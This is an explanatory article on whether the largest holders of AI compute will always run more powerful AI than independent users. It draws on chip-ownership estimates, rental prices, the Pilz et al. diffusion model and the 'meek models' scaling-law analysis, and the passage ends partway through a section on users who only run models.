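# Will the owners of the most computing hardware always run more powerful AI than independent users?

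## What the claim says and who holds the hardware

AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Researchers call the amount of arithmetic these chips do "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A few companies control the equivalent of a million or more leading AI chips, while a hobbyist has one graphics card or rents a few chips by the hour. One claim is that whoever controls the largest pools of chips can always use their full capacity to stay ahead of anyone who owns or rents less.

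A model needs compute at two stages, training and inference. The developer uses training compute once, to produce the model, by running huge quantities of text and other data through the system and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Whoever runs the finished model then needs inference compute for every question.

Large developers divide their chips between research, training and serving customers, so none of them can use all its chips on one problem without cutting off its customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half to serve around a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data release from the research institute Epoch AI. Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to research. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9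 billion, including $2.4 billion for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use.

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run such an open-weight model without paying to train it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their frontier models (the most capable at a given date) but keep the weights private, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. This secrecy gives a laboratory an advantage separate from the amount of hardware it has for running models. If a laboratory and an outsider each had a thousand identical chips, the laboratory would still run more powerful AI if it alone had the better model. Hardware would explain that difference only to the extent that it made training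 the better model possible.

### What "more powerful" and "always" can mean

One person's AI may be more powerful than another's because it uses a better model, which solves problems the other model fails at. Or both people may have the same model, but the one with more hardware uses more computation per task, letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. A large hardware owner can also run more copies at once. Ten thousand copies can process ten thousand contracts in the time one copy needs for one, though each copy is no more capable than a hobbyist's. Finally, more or better hardware can give faster answers, which matters a great deal in trading or defending a network but hardly at all in drafting a letter.

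When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone with adequate hardware gets the better model, but whoever has more chips can still run it for longer, run more copies and run it faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (models that work through a task by themselves) at the same time if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models.

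"Always" is just as ambiguous. Let L(t) be the performance of the large holder's AI at date t, I(t) the performance of the independent user's AI, and D(t) = L(t) − I(t) the gap between them.

- Ahead at every date: D(t) > 0 for all t.
- Ahead by a constant margin: D(t) = c for all t, with c above zero.
- Ahead by a growing margin: D(t) rises with t.

Suppose the large holder scores 60, 80 and 90 on a test in three successive years, and the independent user scores 50, 75 and 89. The large holder is ahead every year, but its lead shrinks from ten points to one. The argument that more chips never hurt supports only the weakest of these readings, and people who make the claim usually want to establish a stronger one.

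Whether the lead is measured in time or performance also matters, because the same delay produces a larger performance gap when progress is faster. If the frontier gains 10 points a year, a user six months behind trails by 5 points, but if progress doubles to 20 points a year, a six-month delay leaves that user 10 points behind.

### What each kind of user can get

The smallest useful set-up is one consumer graphics card in a home computer, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. Memory is the main constraint. If a model does not fit in the card's memory, the user has to shrink it or accept very slow answers. People also rent such cards out. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which collects listings from more than 35 providers, lists the 5090 from about 14 cents an hour.

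A more serious user rents a server with eight data-centre chips. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In mid-October 2026, customers of specialised AI clouds actually paid $2.74 per chip per hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the transaction price, eight chips cost about $22 an hour, or $16,000 for a month of continuous use.

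Prices for newer chips are harder to establish. The cheapest listing for Nvidia's B200 on GPUTable is $3.06 an hour, while the implied price in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) is $9.52. The price depends on the chip's generation, the provider, the contract and the type of service, as S&P Global Energy noted when it launched daily price assessments for the market. For example, an interruptible service lets the provider take the chips back, so its lowest prices are a poor guide to the cost of dependable capacity.

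Rents also rose in 2026, although ageing chips would normally be expected to get cheaper. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that, between January and October, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, a close relative of the H100. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and so has an interest in demand appearing strong, though the underlying data come from a separate firm, Ornn Data. Customers who rent by the hour pay the higher price immediately, while those with fixed-price contracts for several years do not.

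Brokers in China offer H100 servers in batches of 128, or 1,024 chips, and renting a cluster of that size would cost about $2 million a month at the $2.74 rate. In October 2026, a provider in east China asked 84,000 yuan per server per month on a five-year contract, about 3,000 yuan less than another quote for one year, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. The premium for quick delivery can be larger than the premium for a shorter contract. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* gives a price for H200 servers available within about 20 days that was 14% above an earlier five-year quote, but cautions that the two contracts are not directly comparable.

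A frontier laboratory has far more hardware. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use chips equivalent to roughly 1.7 million H100s, or about 218,000 of the eight-chip servers. Its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, and a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build, on Epoch AI's figures. Renting that much computing power at $2.74 per chip per hour would cost around $4.8 million an hour, and that many chips are not available to rent. In China, Shanghai Metals Market described the supply of H200s for quick delivery as tightening rapidly after customers took 384 servers in about a week.

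### Who has the use of the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were still in crates or waiting for power. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15% of the running total.

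In September 2026 Epoch AI followed this with estimates for five American laboratories at the end of 2025. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which sets out the methods.

| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
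| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres, now SpaceX's, plus some rented capacity |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million chips that were probably running. So the five best-equipped laboratories together had less than half of the world's AI compute, unless installation is much slower than Epoch AI assumes. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, scientific computing, and people running open-weight models.

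To compare different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7, which Google designed itself, counts as about 2.3 H100s by this method. Epoch AI estimates the world total mainly from chip sellers' accounts, splitting their revenue by type of chip and dividing by estimated prices.

Epoch AI has to estimate the laboratories' hardware from whatever they have disclosed. OpenAI said its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a little earlier. It divides the added power by what each type of chip draws in its server, then converts the chip counts into H100-equivalents. As a check, it converted OpenAI's reported cloud bill ($16.3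 billion in 2025) into chips at the going rental prices and got 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures.

The other estimates are less reliable. Anthropic's rests largely on a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the mismatch, but Epoch AI does not claim to have resolved it. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind starts from the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, subtracts those not yet installed to get 3.4 million, and assigns DeepMind 46% of the remainder. That share "involves significant guesswork", and the corresponding share for Meta is no better founded. The figure for SpaceXAI is more reliable because SpaceX has published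 details of its data centres, although the documentation gives 635,000 and the launch post 615,000. The estimates are good enough to show that each laboratory has at least hundreds of thousands of chips, but not whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more.

The evidence for 2026 is more about spending than chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November post listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because their spending is growing faster than that, the two companies are probably taking a larger share of the world's chips, though some of the extra money may have gone to higher rents.

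The leaders can widen their margin by absorbing everyone else's supply only until little of that supply is left. Epoch AI works through a case in which the two companies start with 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than the total. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the industry can supply chips.

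H100-equivalents also don't fully measure what a fleet can do, because running a model depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw arithmetic. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and these links, while compute capacity on the older measure grew 2.6-fold. Two holders with equal totals in the table could therefore differ a good deal in how many agents they can run.

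### Owning chips and controlling them

The five largest American data-centre companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

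If "the owners of the most hardware" is read literally, the claim is already false, though for an uninteresting reason: the companies with the most chips don't necessarily build the best AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, with 166 points, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Oracle owns far more chips than either company but uses them primarily to supply cloud customers. Amazon and Microsoft have their own laboratories, but in Epoch AI's judgement these appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

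The claim is best tested by looking at who controls large amounts of computing capacity. A company controls chips if it has the right to decide what they do for long enough to plan a training run or a product around them. An owner has that right until it leases the chips to someone else, and a company that leases chips for several years has it too. By this definition, OpenAI and Anthropic are large compute holders, and Oracle mostly is not.

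OpenAI and a hobbyist may both rent from a cloud company, so renting does not distinguish the independent user either. They differ in how much they rent and for how long. Anthropic typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its listing documents include about $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, at least $114.5 billion for Google's chips until 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon until 2036, and Anthropic owes the Google and Amazon minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. An amended filing put its total commitments at about $895 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. No independent user can sign contracts like these, which guarantee a laboratory its chips when demand is high.

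Large customers do not necessarily pay less per chip. Hindustan Times reported that when demand exceeded Anthropic's reserved capacity in the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at significantly higher cost than under its long contracts. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, well above the $2.74 an hour for which single H100s were renting. The comparison is rough because the H100-equivalent measure leaves out some strengths of the newer chips, but it suggests that buyers at this scale pay a premium for volume.

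Under the same deal, the world's largest owner of AI chips rents more from a competitor. Google in turn devotes about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. xAI built Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, for its own use and had the first part running in September 2024. SpaceX later acquired xAI, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. An ownership table would list those chips under SpaceX, although Anthropic's models run on them.

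Control through a lease has weak points. Tom's Hardware found that either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their agreement on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Anthropic's access to that capacity is therefore far less secure than its access under the Amazon and Google contracts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably cannot move those chips to research, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its total.

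## The case that the largest compute holders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead even though AI gets cheaper to train every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They accept that if costs keep falling like this, a hobbyist will eventually be able to afford anything a laboratory can build today, but they argue that the same savings let the biggest spenders build something better. They adapted the argument from earlier work by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe on what happens when AI systems need less data.

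### One curve, two effects

In the model, a developer spends i dollars on training compute. The price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations that money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here p is performance in a narrow sense, such as the error rate on a test. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capability, meaning the real problems a model can solve, because a smooth rise in performance can suddenly produce a new capability. The formula assumes that the developer has enough training data.

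The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given ImageNet score about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, those rates give a fourfold gain from hardware and a 40-fold gain from algorithms, or 160-fold combined. That is close to the actual fall in cost between 2017 and 2021, which was 200-fold.

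Better chips and algorithms reduce the money needed to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let anyone with a fixed budget train a better model, called the performance effect. Because the same improvements produce both effects, falling costs help laboratories as well as hobbyists, except where extra spending no longer improves performance.

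### Three budgets over three periods

Pilz and colleagues describe three kinds of developer. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company building AI into its products, invests significantly but doesn't try to lead. An individual or small research group spends very little. All three want "Capability X", which requires a level of performance that none of them can reach at first. The large investor reaches it after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after two, and the individual after three.

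Their diagram has no numbers, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose the three spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and efficiency improves 100-fold each period. Suppose also that performance rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in spending or efficiency, and that Capability X requires 100 points.

| Period | Large investor ($100 million) | Secondary actor ($1 million) | Individual ($10,000) |
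|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 (reaches X) | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 (reaches X) | 80 |
| 3 | 140 | 120 | 100 (reaches X) |

The improvement that brings the individual to 100 points also takes the large investor from 120 to 140, where there may be a Capability Y that nobody else has. The gap between them stays at 40. If A is the efficiency everyone has at a given date, a budget of i gives a performance of 10 log₁₀(A × i). Subtracting the individual's score from the large investor's cancels A and leaves 10 times the logarithm of the ratio of their budgets.

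The constant gap depends on that logarithm, but the large investor keeps the weakest kind of lead, D(t) > 0, as long as more money buys more performance at every date. If returns to spending diminish faster than in the example, or the measure has a maximum, the gap shrinks. Pilz and colleagues write that large investors "maintain a performance advantage" if there is no ceiling on performance. They add that in a contest such as trading or litigation, a small advantage may be enough to win.

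At the ImageNet rates, a 100-fold gain takes about three and a half years, so the individual would reach Capability X about seven years after the large investor. Until the secondary actor reaches Capability X, only the large investor can use or sell it, and Pilz and colleagues expect the investor to face little or no competition.

They expect smaller companies to specialise in response. When they wrote in 2023, several small language models already outperformed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in niches such as finance and coding assistance, but scored well below it on general tests. So the claim that the largest developers stay ahead was false even then if it meant that they led at every task.

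### Relaxing the assumptions

In the example, each developer's spending stays constant, all developers benefit equally from better chips and methods, and each can use only the models it has trained itself. Pilz and colleagues then relax each of these assumptions. Relaxing either of the first two increases the large investor's lead.

Spending has grown fastest among the largest compute holders. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In the example, a large investor that also multiplied its budget by ten each period would score 80, 110, 140 and 170, and its lead over the individual would grow from 40 points to 70. Pilz and colleagues think spending can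 grow exponentially only for a limited time. When that growth ends, the lead in the example stops growing but doesn't shrink.

Large developers also benefit more from efficiency gains. They can afford the researchers who discover better methods, they increasingly keep those methods secret, and some design their own chips. If private methods made the large investor ten times as efficient as everyone else, it would gain another ten points. That part of the lead would come from secrecy, although the same money pays for the chips and the researchers.

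The third assumption is the least realistic, because people who can't train a model can pay to use someone else's, download a published one, or steal one. A developer that sells access can set the price and block misuse, but it permanently loses that control if it publishes the weights. If the large investor in the example published its period-3 model, the individual would jump from 100 points to 140 without spending anything on training. The seven-year delay therefore applies only to people who train their own models, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. The individual would still need hardware to run the model, and the formula leaves out that cost.

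A shortage of training data could also erode the lead of the largest compute holders. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 projection that growing training runs could exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026. Extra compute would then improve models less, and a developer with exclusive data might overtake one with more chips. But better algorithms also reduce the amount of data a model needs, so a shortage would not necessarily stop progress.

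### Zuckerberg's case for a lead in compute

Pilz and colleagues were mainly interested in what governments should do. If the biggest spenders are first to find new capabilities, they are probably also first to find the dangerous ones, which gives them some time to build defences before others catch up. Even if performance reached a ceiling, a large compute holder could run more copies of a model than an attacker, or run them faster.

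Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in a July 2024 letter defending the company's decision to publish the weights of its Llama models. He argued that companies and governments with large amounts of compute would be able to use their own AI to police less sophisticated actors who misused open models, provided everyone had "access to similar generations of models", as TIME reported. These companies and governments would be ahead because they could run much the same models as the attackers on more chips, whereas the large investor in Pilz and colleagues' example is ahead because it has trained a better model.

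Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to hold on to power. He also thought AI-powered attacks were a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. Chaudhry doesn't dispute that more compute brings more power, but he objects that the wrong people may have it. In a poor country, the government may well have less compute than its attackers.

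Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, doubted that more power would mean more protection. He argued that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed, and that a virus can kill in days while a treatment may take years to deploy. Pilz and colleagues also worry that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. In such a field, the larger compute holder could have the more powerful AI and still fail to stop an attack.

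Zuckerberg's August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, mainly warns against concentrated control, so it seems at first to contradict the letter. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

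Yet the essay repeats the 2024 argument. Police and armies already have more weapons and intelligence than the public, and with AI the defenders will have "more compute to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". The two positions are consistent if Zuckerberg objects to exclusive models but accepts that the institutions that protect the public will have more chips to run the shared ones on. He now also wants laboratories to give governments a head start by sharing new models with them before training is finished.

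The lawyer example is harder to reconcile with this. If extra compute gets more intelligence out of the same model, the litigant who can pay for more compute has the better lawyer. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more. An auction might keep prices low, but the richer litigant could still buy more. His argument about public safety depends on extra compute making a large difference, but if it does, his argument about the courts fails.

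Meta also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

The essay describes one way the largest hardware holder could lose its lead. Zuckerberg writes that an AI system working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. With a 100-fold gain, it would need only about 1%. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, this would be a jump in f_a that other developers don't share. They mention a similar feedback in a footnote, but expect it to favour large investors, who would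 have the most capable models to use for research.

Self-improvement of this kind could change the ranking among large holders without helping a hobbyist much. One per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, far more than a hobbyist owns. Zuckerberg argues that Meta, the other frontier laboratories and the cloud companies should build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to goals that people choose. Several very large holders would then still have the hardware, but individuals would have a say in its use.

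### Does the company with the most hardware have the best model?

Having the most chips does not guarantee having the best models. The usual example is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has one of the world's two largest AI data centres, but its models have not led.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

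Even if the largest compute holder were always ahead, it would not always be the same company. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, and sites built for Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record.

SpaceXAI's models have nearly caught up with the leading models. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Grok had gained 23 points since version 4.3.

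Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In November, Musk said that his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months but gave no benchmark results. Anthropic had introduced a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before. Musk's admission is believable because it goes against his interest in promoting his own product, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

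The size of Colossus 2, Musk's largest data centre, is a poor guide to how much compute SpaceXAI itself can use, however. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and cost $35.8 billion, and lists Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI. Anthropic, which made the model Musk was praising, has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to a passage from SpaceX's listing documents quoted in Willison (2026). The same passage describes Grok 5 as training at Colossus 2.

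A single site is also only part of a company's computing hardware. All of Colossus 2 would amount to less than two-thirds of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using across its sites at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI had about 615,000 then, the fewest of the five large American laboratories. Grok trailed, as those figures would suggest. More surprisingly, eight months later it scored the same as a model from OpenAI, which had started the year with almost three times the hardware. SpaceXAI expanded quickly in between, but it is unclear how much of the new capacity it kept for its own use.

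SpaceX had reason to rent out computing capacity at Colossus 1, because the site had more than "Grok's user base never grew into", as Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook put it in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic needed more capacity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the company expected the more than 300 megawatts it was taking at the site to let it raise customers' usage limits. A popular model brings in money to buy or rent more chips, so when a company has both a leading model and a great deal of hardware, the model may have helped it get the hardware as well as resulted from it.

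Meta is the other common counterexample. Chan and Ortutay write that it has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Yet its AI laboratory had only about a sixth less compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and its planned Hyperion data centre is the fourth largest on Epoch AI's list of future sites.

Meta's chip total also overstates what its researchers have, because its other businesses share the chips. Meta is still competitive. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 among the releases that had shifted the frontier of intelligence against cost.

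Both companies show that hardware alone doesn't guarantee powerful AI. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about their own model, noting that training at this scale is a hard engineering problem that needs talented researchers. In Musk's account of Grok 4.8, his engineers did two jobs that more chips would not have done. They spent considerable time cleaning the data that teaches the model to follow instructions, and they rewrote much of the software for training and running it.

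But neither company's example shows that hardware is unnecessary. SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 77,000 eight-chip servers, and a serious independent user rents one. Better staff, data or methods can make up for a threefold difference in hardware between two laboratories, but that is weak evidence that they can make up for a difference of tens of thousands of times.

A counterexample would be a model near the frontier whose developer had very little hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes closer than any model from Meta or SpaceXAI. It scored just below Grok 4.6 in August, and Chinese companies together own only slightly more than 5% of the world's AI compute. Moonshot has only part of that, though it may also rent chips abroad. But 5% of the world's AI compute equals about a million H100s, and even a small share of that is far more than any independent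 user has.

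## The case that users with small budgets catch up

In the worked example of Pilz and colleagues' argument, every tenfold increase in compute added ten points, however much compute a developer already had. If each tenfold increase instead added less than the one before, the biggest spenders would gain less and less from spending more. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that language models work this way, and that people with small budgets will eventually have models almost as good as the best.

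Gundlach and two colleagues at MIT call a model "meek" if someone trains or runs it with limited resources. "Fixed-budget model" is a plainer name, because the budget never grows in the case they work out. They presented their paper as a poster at a 2025 workshop on AI governance at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

### Loss and the scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. At each position it gives every possible token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

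Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Gundlach and colleagues use a formula that comes from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. It assumes that the developer divides its compute between a larger model and more data in the best proportion:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the loss. The 1.7 is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly which word a writer will choose next. More compute reduces only the first term, the avoidable loss.

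Each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's loss by less than the one before, because it removes 30% of whatever avoidable loss remains. If the avoidable loss starts at 0.85, the first increase removes 0.26, the second 0.18 and the third 0.12.

### A growing budget against a constant one

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a user who always has $1,000 to train a model. At their figure of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the user can initially buy 10^20 FLOP and train a model with a loss of 2.55, of which 0.85 is avoidable. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, $1,000 rents an eight-chip server for about two days.

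A developer also starts with $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. The compute used in large training runs grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4, which leaves 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.57 for growth in spending.

Better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold) benefit the developer and the user equally. Together they raise the user's effective compute 3.92-fold a year. Effective compute is the amount of compute the user would have needed to get the same result with the methods of year 0. The developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, because its spending grows too.

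Let D(t) be the developer's lead after t years, measured as the user's loss minus the developer's. The floor of 1.7 cancels, leaving:

D(t) = 1070 × (3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)

= 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

The user's avoidable loss therefore falls by 19% a year and the developer's by 34%.

| Year | Developer's budget | User's loss ($1,000 budget) | Developer's loss | Lead |
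|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $581,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $338 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

By year 10 the developer spends more than 300,000 times as much as the user, yet its lead is less than half its peak. The developer's loss is almost at the floor, so it has little left to improve, while the user's loss is still falling. The lead cannot exceed the user's avoidable loss, which is 0.10 by then, so even an infinite budget would raise the developer's lead only from 0.09 to 0.10.

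No company could spend $114 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the result changed little when they let budget growth slow or stop after five years. If the developer kept its budget at $581,000 from year 5, its lead in year 10 would be 0.06.

Faster growth in spending makes little difference to the developer's lead either. Gundlach and colleagues date year 0 to 2017, when $1,000 would have paid for a leading model. On their assumed spending path, the developer would have spent about $2 million on a model in 2023, far below the $100 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost. Using $100 million instead raises the lead for that year from 0.17 to 0.20.

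In the model, the developer is still ahead at every date after the start, which is consistent with the weakest version of the claim, D(t) > 0. But the model contradicts the versions in which the lead stays constant or grows, at least when the lead is measured by loss.

The user falls further behind in time, even though the difference in loss nearly disappears. On a logarithmic scale, the user's effective compute grows about 52% as fast as the developer's, so in year 10 the user has the model that the developer had a little after year 5, and in year 20 the one from a little after year 10. The delay doubles from about five years to almost ten. It matters more than the difference in loss only if the developer did something valuable with those last small improvements.

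### When the lead is largest

To find the peak, write α for the exponent 0.155, g for the yearly gain that both share (3.92) and s for the yearly growth in the developer's spending (3.57). The developer's lead stops growing at the moment when both avoidable losses are falling by the same absolute amount:

ln(g) × g^(−αt) = ln(g × s) × (g × s)^(−αt)

Dividing both sides by ln(g) × (g × s)^(−αt) leaves s^(αt) = ln(g × s) ÷ ln(g). Taking logarithms then gives the time of the peak:

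t = ln[ln(g × s) ÷ ln(g)] ÷ (α × ln s)

With these parameters, the numerator of the paper's formula is ln(2.64 ÷ 1.37) = 0.66 and the denominator is 0.155 × 1.27 = 0.197, so the lead peaks after about 3.3 years. Murray's article for MIT's business school, *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, instead puts the peak at roughly five years.

The formula doesn't include the initial budget. Its starting point is the date when that budget was enough to train a leading model. GPT-2 cost OpenAI an estimated $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so a developer's lead over users who still have that much to spend should have peaked in the early to middle 2020s.

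The exponent matters much more. With the exponent of 0.057 from an older scaling law, published in 2020, the formula puts the peak at about nine years, and Gundlach and colleagues report about ten. For the same avoidable loss at the start, a smaller exponent stretches the curve over a longer period without changing the height of its peak. With 0.057, the lead would take about 27 years to fall to 0.09, instead of 10 years.

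The 2020 study's exponent of 0.057 is probably too low, because the study used small models and made errors that later researchers identified. But 0.155 may be too high. The same MIT group later measured an exponent of 0.093 in its own experiments (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). That value would put the peak at five and a half years. The exponent also depends on the data and on how text is split into tokens, so it is still unclear which value to use.

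### Users who only run models

Most independent users never train an AI model, so Gundlach and colleagues also modeled a user who pays a constant one cent per million tokens and runs the best AI model available at that price.

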